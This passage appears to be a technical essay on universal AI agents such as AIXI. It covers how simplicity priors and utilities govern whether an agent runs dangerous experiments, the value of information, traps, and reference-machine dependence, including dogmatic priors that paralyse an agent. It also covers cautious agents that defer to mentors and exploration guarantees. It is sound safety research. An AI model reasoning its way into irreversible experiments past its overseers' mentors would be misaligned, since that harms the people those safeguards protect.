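$$2^k>\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The right-hand side divides what the agent loses if B is true by what it gains if A is true. Each time this ratio doubles, A has to be one bit shorter. At $s=0.99$ the agent needs a difference of 7 bits, and at $s=0.999999$ it needs 20. So the agent will risk losing a million times what it could gain over a difference of 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary computer text. Using a different reference machine can easily change this difference by more than 20 bits, and some machines produce priors under which the agent never explores.

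### Where the attitude to risk comes from

People often call someone cautious for refusing a gamble that is favourable on average. In expected utility theory, this caution comes from the shape of the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for it, since the average prize is 10,000. A pauper should not, because the first few thousand ducats matter far more to him than the next few thousand.

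The button works the same way. Suppose the safe action secures 64% of some resource, while pressing secures all of it under A and none under B. Three agents share a prior but value the resource differently:

| Utility of a share $x$ | Utility of the safe 64% | Agent presses if A is shorter by at least |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.80 | 3 bits |
| $x$ | 0.64 | 1 bit |
| $x^2$ | 0.41 | 0 bits |

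The first agent, like the pauper, gets most of its utility from the first part of the resource. The third agent gets most of its utility from the last part and will gamble at even odds. A designer can make such an agent more careful by changing its utilities or its prior, but changing the prior also changes what the agent predicts.

### Buying a safe test

An agent can often gather information before it acts. Suppose a safe test would reveal with certainty whether A or B is true. If A is 4 bits shorter than B, then without the test the agent would press, with an expected utility of 0.941. With the test, it presses only if A is true and otherwise takes the safe action, so its expected utility is 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 0.9 ≈ 0.994. The test is therefore worth running if doing so reduces utility by less than about 0.053.

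If A is only 3 bits shorter, the agent would play safe without the test. The test is then worth more, about 0.089, because it will probably show that the button works. If A is 10 bits shorter, the test is worth less than 0.001. Information is most valuable to the agent near the point where it is undecided. An agent that is already confident will skip the test and take the risk if the test's drawbacks outweigh the small chance of disaster it would remove.

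Like the walker's free weather forecast, a free test never lowers the agent's expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the argument and its assumptions. For an action $a$ and a test result $e$, let

$$g(a,e)=\sum_h P(h)\,P(e\mid h)\,U(a,h)$$

where $h$ runs over the hypotheses. This is the part of the action's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is $e$. An agent that acts now must choose one action for all results, so it gets the largest row total. An agent that waits can choose the best action for each result, so it gets the total of the largest entries in the columns. For the button, with A shorter by 4 bits:

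| | Test shows A | Test shows B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.941 | 0 | 0.941 |
| Safe action | 0.847 | 0.053 | 0.900 |
| Best in each column | 0.941 | 0.053 | 0.994 |

The bottom total can never be smaller than a total above it, since each of its entries is the largest in its column:

$$\sum_e\max_a g(a,e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e g(a,e)$$

The gain is above zero whenever the result might change the decision. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version of this before Good did, in a 1920s note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

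### Tests that destroy what they test

Good's proof uses the same utilities $U(a,h)$ before and after the test, so it assumes that testing doesn't change the world in any way that matters and that the same actions remain available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

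Pressing the button is a test of this kind. It reveals with certainty whether A or B is true, but if B is true, the agent loses everything and has no safe action left. So Good's theorem gives no reason to press. The agent has to count the damage and the information together, which AIXI's formula does automatically.

The agent is uncertain which tests are safe and which are destructive. Some programs in AIXI's prior output a disaster when the agent merely reads a gauge or looks through a window. An agent that considers all programs can therefore never be certain that a test is safe, though it may give very little weight to the programs in which that test leads to disaster.

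Skyrms points out that the proof also requires the agent to be sure that it will keep reasoning properly. His example is a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He is better off without the experiment. An artificial agent faces a similar danger if an experiment might alter the agent's program.

The blog essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) adds cases in which knowledge changes the value of an action. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. A free plot summary is available, but it would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without reading it. A commenter on the essay suggests treating reading the novel with and without knowing the villain as two different actions. On that description, reading the summary removes an option, so Good's theorem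 no longer applies.

### How much future the agent has

Suppose the agent faces the same choice at each of $N$ steps, instead of only once, and receives 0.9 each time it takes the safe option. How much it loses from a failed experiment then depends on what it can do afterwards.

If the button under B merely wastes one step, the agent can return to the safe action. Trying the button once gains 0.1 on every step if A is true and loses 0.9 once if B is true, so it is worthwhile when

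$$0.1\,N\,P(A)>0.9\,\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr),\qquad\text{or}\qquad N>\frac{9}{2^k}$$

When B is shorter by 4 bits, the right-hand side is 9 × 16 = 144. An agent with more than 144 steps ahead of it will press the button even though it is 94% sure that the attempt will fail.

The result is different if the button under B is a trap, a situation from which the agent can never regain the value it could have had. If every later step yields 0, pressing is worth $N\times P(A)$ over N steps and playing safe is worth $N\times 0.9$. N cancels out, so the agent still needs A to be 4 bits shorter than B before it presses. But the safe test becomes far more valuable as the future gets longer. If A is shorter by 4 bits, the test is worth 0.053 per step, or about 53 over 1,000 steps. A long horizon therefore encourages the agent to experiment when losses are temporary and to investigate carefully first when they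 could be permanent.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter work through a case of the first kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). An agent can take action 0, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or action 1, which gives a reward of 0 before some unknown date and 1 from that date on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the date never arriving and 1/4 to its having already arrived, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later dates. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and normalises values so that a constant reward of 0.5 has value 0.5.

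An agent that never tries action 1 gets 0.5. An agent that tries it once at the start, and returns to action 0 if it fails, gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the best policy must explore early. With a general discount factor $\gamma$ in place of 0.9, the second agent gets $0.25+0.375\gamma$. This exceeds 0.5 only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3, so a more short-sighted agent would not try action 1.

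If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and it fails, the probability that the date never arrives rises to 102/103. A further attempt is then worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent stops. If the date is actually step 200, it permanently misses out on twice its present reward. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat too little exploration as a fault, as well as too much. Designers can force an agent to keep exploring, but that creates other dangers. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think it is reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk.

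### Many dangerous hypotheses

A real simplicity prior contains infinitely many hypotheses, so the agent compares the total weight of the safe ones with the total weight of the dangerous ones. Suppose the only safe hypothesis is 10 bits long, and 32 dangerous hypotheses are each 14 bits long. Each dangerous hypothesis has a sixteenth of the safe one's weight, but together they have twice its weight. The probability that the button works is therefore 1/3, and the agent leaves it alone, even though pressing is safe under the shortest hypothesis.

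The extra length of the dangerous hypotheses may be misleading. All 32 might begin with the same 9 bits, which make the button fatal, and use the other 5 bits to specify the manner of death. Each of these $2^5=32$ hypotheses has weight $2^{-14}$, so their total weight is $2^{-9}$, the weight of the shared beginning. Adding details to a hypothesis splits its weight among the variants but doesn't reduce the total. The agent's decision therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify that the button is fatal, without specifying how it kills.

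Hutter proves a general form of this in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). If a simple computable rule sorts detailed hypotheses into coarser ones, the total weight in each group equals, up to a constant factor, the weight the prior would give the coarse hypothesis directly. The constant limits what we can conclude about dangerous experiments. The agent's choice can change when a 3-bit difference becomes a 4-bit one, which is only a factor of 2, and the theorem allows much larger factors. Also, no general procedure can sort programs into safe and fatal ones, because a program may output the fatal percept only after an arbitrarily long computation.

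*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, a forum proposal, makes the prior steeper by dividing a program's weight by 4 or 8 for each extra bit, instead of by 2. The proposal is meant to reduce the influence of hypotheses that contain agents, but it would also affect the decision about the button. With a factor of 4, the 32 dangerous hypotheses together have an eighth of the safe one's weight, so the button has a 0.889 probability of working. With a factor of 8, the probability is 0.992, and the agent presses the button. If the shortest hypothesis had been a fatal one, the steeper prior would have made the agent more cautious.

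### The price of an exception

An agent about to do something new usually knows a good deal about similar actions. Suppose it has pressed many buttons on a panel and each has turned on a light. One hypothesis is that every button turns on a light, and another is that every button does except number 734,508, which explodes. As with the emeralds that change colour, the second hypothesis takes more bits to describe, because the description must include the button's number and the explosion.

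Hutter's 2007 paper puts a figure on the cost for the simplest case, a sequence of observations that have all been the same. After $n$ ones in a row, the Solomonoff prior gives the next observation a probability of being zero of

$$M(0\mid 1^n)\approx 2^{-K(n)}$$

up to a constant factor. A program that breaks the pattern at this point has to specify the point, which takes $K(n)$ bits. For most values of $n$ the result is no more than about $1/n$, so after a million identical observations the chance of a break is typically around one in a million or less.

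The same reasoning applies to untried actions. Singling out one unremarkable button from a million takes about 20 bits, far more than the 4 bits the agent needs when the safe action is worth 0.9, so it presses the button without a test. A simplicity prior extends known regularities, good or bad, to actions the agent has never taken. If all the other buttons in one row have exploded, the agent expects the last one to explode too.

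The protection is weaker where the exception is easy to describe. Hutter points out that $K(n)$ is small for some large numbers, such as $2^{20}$, which can be specified by its exponent. A Solomonoff predictor therefore assigns a higher probability to a break on day $2^{20}$ than on a typical day of similar number. Hutter compares this to the expectation of software failures on 1 January 2000 and does not find it completely absurd. The probabilities of a break have a finite sum over all days, so such peaks cannot be too high or too frequent. They are also less sharp if the predictor doesn't know on which day the sequence began.

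The only red button on the panel is the equivalent of day $2^{20}$, because "except the red one" is a short addition to any law. Many experiments are more like the red button than button number 734,508, because they interest the experimenter for a reason that is simple to state, such as reaching the highest energy so far or using a new substance for the first time. The simplicity prior penalises exceptions for these experiments less, so it gives the agent less assurance that the usual law will hold.

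A fatal exception and a wonderful one at the same place can take about the same number of bits to describe, in which case the prior gives them similar probabilities. Their effect on the decision then depends on the utility function. An agent whose usual outcomes are close to the best possible has little to gain from a pleasant surprise and much to lose from an unpleasant one, so it avoids places where exceptions take few bits to describe. An agent that is doing badly has more to gain and less to lose, so it has an incentive to seek those places out.

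### Should a species ban physics?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008) discusses whether humanity as a whole should allow risky experiments. A participant at a conference on global catastrophic risks had proposed a policy that Yudkowsky considered a ban on all experiments that produce novel physical situations, though the participant disagreed. Under such a ban, people could weigh a rock but not purify radium. The Large Hadron Collider would be illegal because its collisions, though no more energetic than those of cosmic rays, are not exactly the same.

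To make the strongest case for the ban, Yudkowsky imagines that every mathematically possible universe exists, perhaps weighted by the simplicity of its laws. In some of them, an intelligent species destroys its world by mixing substances that nobody had mixed before. He asks whether a larger fraction of species survives with the ban or without it, and does not think the answer is obvious. The comparison is an expected-utility calculation with a simplicity prior, in which only survival has utility. One commenter objected that weighting imaginary universes provides no evidence about ours, but the weights serve only as a prior. A species that has done some chemistry can update on the results, as Yudkowsky does when he notes that alchemy has turned out not to destroy the world easily.

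Another commenter argued that for an experiment to be disastrous, the laws of physics would have to keep matter stable in general, yet make one rare arrangement explosive that never occurs naturally. The laws would need to encode that arrangement, which would make them more complex than laws without the exception. Someone replied that some arrangements that only intelligent life produces are very easy to specify, such as a large amount of matter cooled below 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space. They still considered it implausible that such an arrangement would trigger a catastrophe unless the laws were precisely tuned.

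The argument is sound for disasters that require an exception to the laws, but some disasters follow from laws with no exceptions. A large enough lump of uranium-235 explodes and a small one doesn't, but the same short laws of nuclear physics govern both, so the threshold adds no bits to their description. Marie Curie, Yudkowsky's opening example, died of aplastic anaemia after years of work with radioactive substances, and that required no exception to the laws of physics either. Unlike Curie, an ideal agent can compute what every hypothesis implies for an untried action, so it would foresee the explosion as soon as it had the right laws. Until then, it may give substantial weight to two short sets of laws that agree about all the small lumps but disagree about the large one. This situation is the original model with A and B.

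The decision also depends on what the species would lose by banning the experiment. Yudkowsky notes that radiation therapy has saved far more cancer patients than Curie, and that a ban on physics would have prevented the Industrial Revolution. In the model, a larger loss from the ban means a lower utility for the safe action, so the agent needs a smaller difference in bits between the harmful and harmless hypotheses to justify the experiment. A commenter made a rough estimate for the Large Hadron Collider, suggesting that having all future scientific knowledge early might be worth a 10% risk of destroying the world. If physics is a tenth of that knowledge and the collider provides a hundredth of the physics, the experiment justifies a risk of up to one in 10,000, which corresponds to a difference of a little over 13 bits. Someone replied that a tenth of the knowledge need not have a tenth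 of the value.

Other commenters wanted to do the experiments later. One argued that most science could wait until people had used the safer ways to reduce existing risks and improve their own reasoning. Good's theorem supports this order if little is lost by waiting, because the safer steps may change the decision about the dangerous experiments.

People experiment constantly and mostly survive, but an agent that starts with only a simplicity prior may not be as safe. One reason people survive may be that the universe is regular, so a preference for simple hypotheses gives mostly correct predictions about untried actions. Regularity cannot be the whole explanation, though, since people sometimes do have to experiment. Parents also warn their children about hot stoves, adults rely on what earlier generations learned from harmful mistakes, and evolution has supplied some useful instincts.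 For most of history, it was also very hard for one person's mistake to do irreparable damage to humanity as a whole. The agent would benefit from the regularity of the universe, but it would have none of these other advantages unless it could learn from people before acting.

### What theorems exist

No published theorem appears to determine when an agent with an ordinary simplicity prior will run a dangerous experiment. The closest results change either the agent's decision rule or the range of utilities. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) write in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or steers into them depends on its prior.

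Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that collects its most probable hypotheses until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event from a specified class. The proof does not carry over to AIXI, because AIXI maximises expected utility and this agent does not.

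Ebtekar and Cohen keep the maximisation of expected reward. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. In the button model, replacing the worst outcome of 0 with $-L$ changes the condition for pressing to

$$2^k>\frac{s+L}{1-s}$$

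With $s=0.9$ and $L=1000$, A has to be 14 bits shorter than B instead of 4.

The theorem covers any moment that a short program can pick out, such as the first time the agent presses a red button. For each such moment there is a hypothesis that copies a successful hypothesis up to that point and gives a reward of $-L$ forever after. No earlier observation can refute it, and it costs only the bits of the short program plus a constant. If $L$ is large enough, these hypotheses drag the expected value of the novel action below a fixed threshold. For an event $E$ that takes $K(E)$ bits to describe, it is enough that

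$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the event. If the event took 20 bits to describe and the constant were 10, $L$ would have to be about a billion.

When every available action looks terrible, a plain maximiser would still take the least bad one. Ebtekar and Cohen's full agent instead hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls below the threshold. It also lets a mentor act at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does. With these rules, the maximising part of the agent never triggers the event before a mentor has.

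The guarantee applies equally to harmful and beneficial novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent will not achieve outcomes that require abilities beyond those of its mentors. With a large enough $L$, for example, it would not purify radium until a mentor had done so.

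## How the choice of description language changes behaviour

In the button model, a four-bit difference between two hypotheses was enough to change the agent's decision, and changing the reference machine can easily shift description lengths by more than that. The choice of machine can affect an agent's behaviour indefinitely, whereas its effect on a predictor shrinks as observations come in.

### Simple in which language?

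Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 18. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to guess its value at 0. Two functions that fit these observations are $x$, which gives 0, and the remainder of $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ after division by 19, which gives 9. Most people would call the first function simpler, but the second would have the shorter description in a language with a one-letter name for it and no short way to write the first. Any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives the most probable items the shortest codes.

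A simple change to a universal machine makes it favour a chosen hypothesis $H$. The new machine first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, it runs $H$, and if the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program on the original machine. It can still run every program, so it is also universal. But $H$ now has a one-bit description and a weight of 1/2, while every other program is one bit longer than before.

A predictor recovers from this quickly. Once $H$ makes a definite prediction that fails, the predictor discards it, and the odds among the other hypotheses are the same as on the ordinary machine. For computable sequences, Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), bounds the number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 per bit of the program that generates the sequence. Each extra bit therefore raises the bound by about 1.4 errors, and Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long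 run even on a badly chosen machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that, for such reasons, researchers in this field usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

The guarantee is weaker for a trained predictor that only approximates Solomonoff's. In the error bound of *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), changing the machine can multiply the approximation error by up to $4^c$, where $c$ is the largest difference in description length between the two machines. This factor is about a trillion for $c=20$, but it does not grow with the number of observations.

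An agent's situation is different because it gets no evidence about what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn the value of the actions it doesn't try. If $H$ is wrong only about those actions, no observation will refute it.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this weakness into a theorem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a constant reward of 0.3 has value 0.3. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of hypotheses. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever takes a different action, $\nu$ gives it reward 0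 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". The dogmatic prior combines the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every hypothesis in $\xi$ keeps some weight, so $\xi'$ still covers all computable environments, and there is a universal machine that produces it. The policy $\pi$ must be computable because otherwise no program could check whether the agent was obeying it.

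Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout its history $h$. Since $\nu$ copies $\xi$ along this path, both gave $h$ the same probability, $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is therefore

$$\frac{\frac12\,\nu(h)}{\frac12\,\nu(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The history cancels out, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the agent's probability for $\nu$ starts at 10/11 and is still 10/11 after a million steps of obedience.

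Let $v$ be the value that the ordinary mixture $\xi$ gives to continuing with $\pi$. The agent's options are then:

| | If $\nu$ is true (10/11) | If $\xi$ is right (1/11) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey $\pi$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ |
| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 1/11 ≈ 0.091 |

For any $\varepsilon$, the dogmatic agent values deviating at no more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so it obeys whenever $v$ is above $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, doing nothing has value 0.2 under $\xi$, and some other action has value 0.95. An agent with the ordinary prior takes the other action, but the dogmatic agent values that action at 0.95/11 ≈ 0.086 and goes on doing nothing.

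If the agent disobeyed once and then received any reward, that reward would refute $\nu$ and leave the agent with its ordinary prior. But the agent never disobeys. While it obeys, it assigns its next observation exactly the same probability as $\xi$ does, so the problem can't be detected from its predictions.

The dogmatic machine can be similar to the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine become longer by only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 20 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. A four-bit difference adds fewer than six wrong guesses to a predictor's error bound, but it can determine everything an agent does. AIXI therefore has no invariance theorem like the one for prediction.

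A dogmatic prior can severely harm performance even in easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI does no better, although it could get half the bits right by flipping a coin. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine with a positive average payout.

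AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about its next reward. When it has learned that $\pi$ is about to guess wrongly, obeying is worth almost nothing, so it loses almost nothing by disobeying. An agent's performance also approaches the best possible as it looks further ahead, if its prior contains only certain environments in which it can recover from every mistake. The dogmatic prior cannot arise here because it relies on the threat of a hell, and none of these environments contains one.

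### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction makes the agent indifferent between all policies. It works only for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, after which rewards no longer count. Suppose the agent can output 0 or 1. Before each program, the new machine reads $m$ extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the program; otherwise it passes the action on unchanged.

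All $2^m$ strings of extra bits have equal weight, so the program is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1 whichever action the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own bit. If the agent found out that the machine had swapped its first action, it would still know nothing about whether the machine would swap the second.

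This machine is much stranger than the dogmatic one. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so for an agent that lives for a million steps, every description is more than a million bits long. The machine must also match the agent's lifetime, so the theorem no longer applies if the designers keep the machine but let the agent live longer.

### What happens to AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. The class contains an environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's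 action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not count against the first policy's Pareto optimality. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program stores only one history and one action. Catt therefore considers Pareto optimality too weak a criterion to be useful.

AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

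$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in it. AIXI scores highest only if the measure uses the same machine as the agent. Suppose AIXI's first action on its own machine is $a$. Another machine can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which starting with $a$ leads to reward 0 forever and starting with anything else leads to reward 1 forever. If the measure uses that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

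The dogmatic prior gives the reverse result. With some choice of machine, AIXI does nothing for so long that discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. On that machine's measure, doing nothing scores almost as high as AIXI, which has the maximum score. For any other computable policy, there is a machine that gives the same result. AIXI still has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but we can infer very little from this about how it will behave.

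### Heaven, Hell and the learning phase

Stuart Armstrong explained the result informally with two environments. In both, outputting 0 earns a small reward $\varepsilon$. Outputting 1 earns a reward of 1 in Heaven, but in Hell it ends all rewards forever. If the language makes Hell more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as probable as Heaven, the agent outputs 0 forever, because the small rewards fit both environments equally well and never change the odds. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, Hell's description only needs to be 7 bits shorter than Heaven's, since $2^7=128$ exceeds 100. Armstrong concluded that an AIXI with one prior can be "arbitrarily stupid" by the standards of another.

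Some readers replied that the agent isn't stupid, because anyone who thinks Hell is 128 times as probable as Heaven should not test the difference. They are right about the decision rule, but the prior is wrong, since its odds come from the description language rather than from anything the agent has observed. One reader compared the agent to a society that sacrifices a person every day so that the Sun will rise, and never dares to stop and see what happens.

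Another participant proposed a "pure learning" phase, in which the operator would override the agent's controls and make it try many different outputs so that it could learn that it wasn't in Hell. After a long enough phase, all universal priors should lead to the same conclusions, although this would take extremely long for a very unreasonable prior.

A critic of a proposed learning phase, in which the agent would be forced to explore, asked how the operator would know when it had explored enough. A prior might give a large weight to a world like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the Sun, and no acceptable learning phase could test that. The critic argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, while an agent with a bad prior could still cause a disaster after the phase ended. The phase would help only with priors in between,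 which become good after a known amount of forced exploration, and nobody had specified such a prior. The proposer answered that an agent with limited computing power would need the phase anyway, because it could only approximate a good prior at first.

The critic's objection also applies to the dogmatic prior. An environment could leave every action unpunished while the operator holds the controls, then punish disobedience once the operator lets go. This hypothesis predicts everything in the learning phase as well as $\xi$ does, so its posterior weight does not fall, and a machine can give it a high prior weight as easily as it can $\nu$. Ebtekar and Cohen use hypotheses of this kind to make their agent cautious.

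A learning phase is more useful when the reference machine has not been chosen to favour particular hypotheses. If the agent has tried thousands of new actions and survived, it has ruled out the short hypotheses under which every new action is fatal. The remaining hypotheses under which some new action is fatal have to specify an exception, which usually takes more bits.

### Looking for a natural machine

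Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. Several people in the discussion of Armstrong's argument likewise expected trouble only from a language designed to cause it, and thought an ordinary programming language would be safe. Armstrong shared the intuition but pointed out that it wasn't a proof.

This is a good reply to the indifference prior, which needs a machine with absurdly long programs. It is less convincing against the dogmatic prior. If $\pi$ is simple, $\nu$ also has a fairly short description on an ordinary machine, because it needs only $\pi$, a universal mixture and a rule for punishing deviation. An ordinary machine gives $\nu$ much less than half the total weight, so complete paralysis seems unlikely. But a difference of a few bits can still change a decision about a dangerous experiment, and languages can differ by that much without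 being rigged.

A stronger reply would specify which machines count as natural. One proposal is to require short translations to and from some reference machine. But choosing the reference machine raises the same problem, and the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs only 4 bits for the translation in one direction.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to settle the choice of universal machine by giving more weight to machines that others simulate easily. He calculated how likely each machine is to simulate each of the others when it runs a random program, and looked for a set of weights that these simulations would leave unchanged. He proved that no such weights exist, and argued that other attempts to settle the choice would fail for the same reason.

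Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that any weighted average of the priors of all universal machines is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior is such an average for some weights. The designer therefore has to choose weights instead of a machine, and the set of possible priors is the same. Young calls this a partial answer to the search for natural machines, since it implies that any specially suitable group of priors must come from restricting the weights.

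Another idea is to tighten the definition of a universal machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) compares two definitions. Kolmogorov's requires only that descriptions on the machine be at most a constant longer than on any other. Solomonoff's requires the machine to simulate any other machine when a fixed string of bits precedes the program. The second definition excludes some odd machines, such as one that accepts only programs of even length. It still allows the dogmatic machine, because that machine runs any ordinary program after a fixed string of a few bits.

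Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning everything an observer already knows or can look up. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy on the shelf needs only the title to find it. In their version of the Solomonoff prior, programs can consult a store of all such information, which would include interpreters for every language the observer knows. People would still have to agree on a basic machine to read the store. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too, and argue that the exact choice would then matter little.

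For prediction, this is the most convincing answer so far. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, a rival predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data missing from the store. But their score lets a predictor hedge by spreading its probabilities, and they note that many real tasks require committing to one action. They describe a sequence on which a predictor that must commit to 0 or 1 is wrong every time, even though at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. They add that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally.

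The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem for an agent, because no test of predictions can detect it. While the agent obeys, its predictions are identical to those of the ordinary mixture. A good store of information might still help in practice, since it would include records of what happened to people who took the actions the agent has not tried. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that a predictor which has observed a long run of zeros becomes almost certain that the next bit is zero, while a predictor that only has the run in its store keeps at least some fixed probability for a one, however long the run. An agent that only looked up the records might therefore remain wary of an action that millions of people had survived.

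The remaining option is to rely only on results that hold for every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, and its main theorem about such priors holds for every machine. But such results cannot determine how AIXI will act, because for any computable policy there is a machine on which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above $\varepsilon$.

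### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to collect rewards before it has corrected the biases in its prior. Designers can add a rule that makes it explore more than it would choose to, and with a suitable rule its average performance approaches the best possible on every universal machine. Such an agent would eventually deviate from $\pi$ and discover that $\nu$ was false.

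Armstrong hoped to find a minimum rate of exploration that would work for any reasonable prior. The critic of the learning phase replied with two theories of physics that fit all observations so far, and an experiment that would tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, so the right rate of exploration must depend on the prior. Leike and Hutter acknowledge the same difficulty, noting that BayesExp, an exploring agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Such an action would correct the agent's false belief in hell, but would send it there if the belief were true.

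## Guaranteed learning and the danger of destruction

Designers who add exploration to a Bayesian agent usually want a guarantee that it will end up acting well in any environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this guarantee. Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve in environment $\mu$ after the history $h$, and let $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ be the value that the agent's own policy $\pi$ achieves from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap

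$$V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$$

shrinks to zero in every environment of a class, such as all computable environments. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero.

Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on is weakly optimal, because the fraction of steps on which it does so shrinks to zero. It isn't strongly optimal, because each of these mistakes lowers its value by the same amount. An agent that pulls the worse lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ is strongly optimal, because the gap between its value and the optimal value shrinks along with that probability. It still pulls the worse lever infinitely often, because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite.

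A Bayes-optimal agent has the highest average performance over its hypotheses, weighted by its prior, so it can do badly in an environment with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ and lose almost nothing on average. Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on these weights, so an agent that fails in even one environment, however long that environment's description, is not asymptotically optimal. But an asymptotically optimal agent can take any amount of time to learn, and its losses while learning don't count against it.

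### Why AIXI falls short

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010 Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

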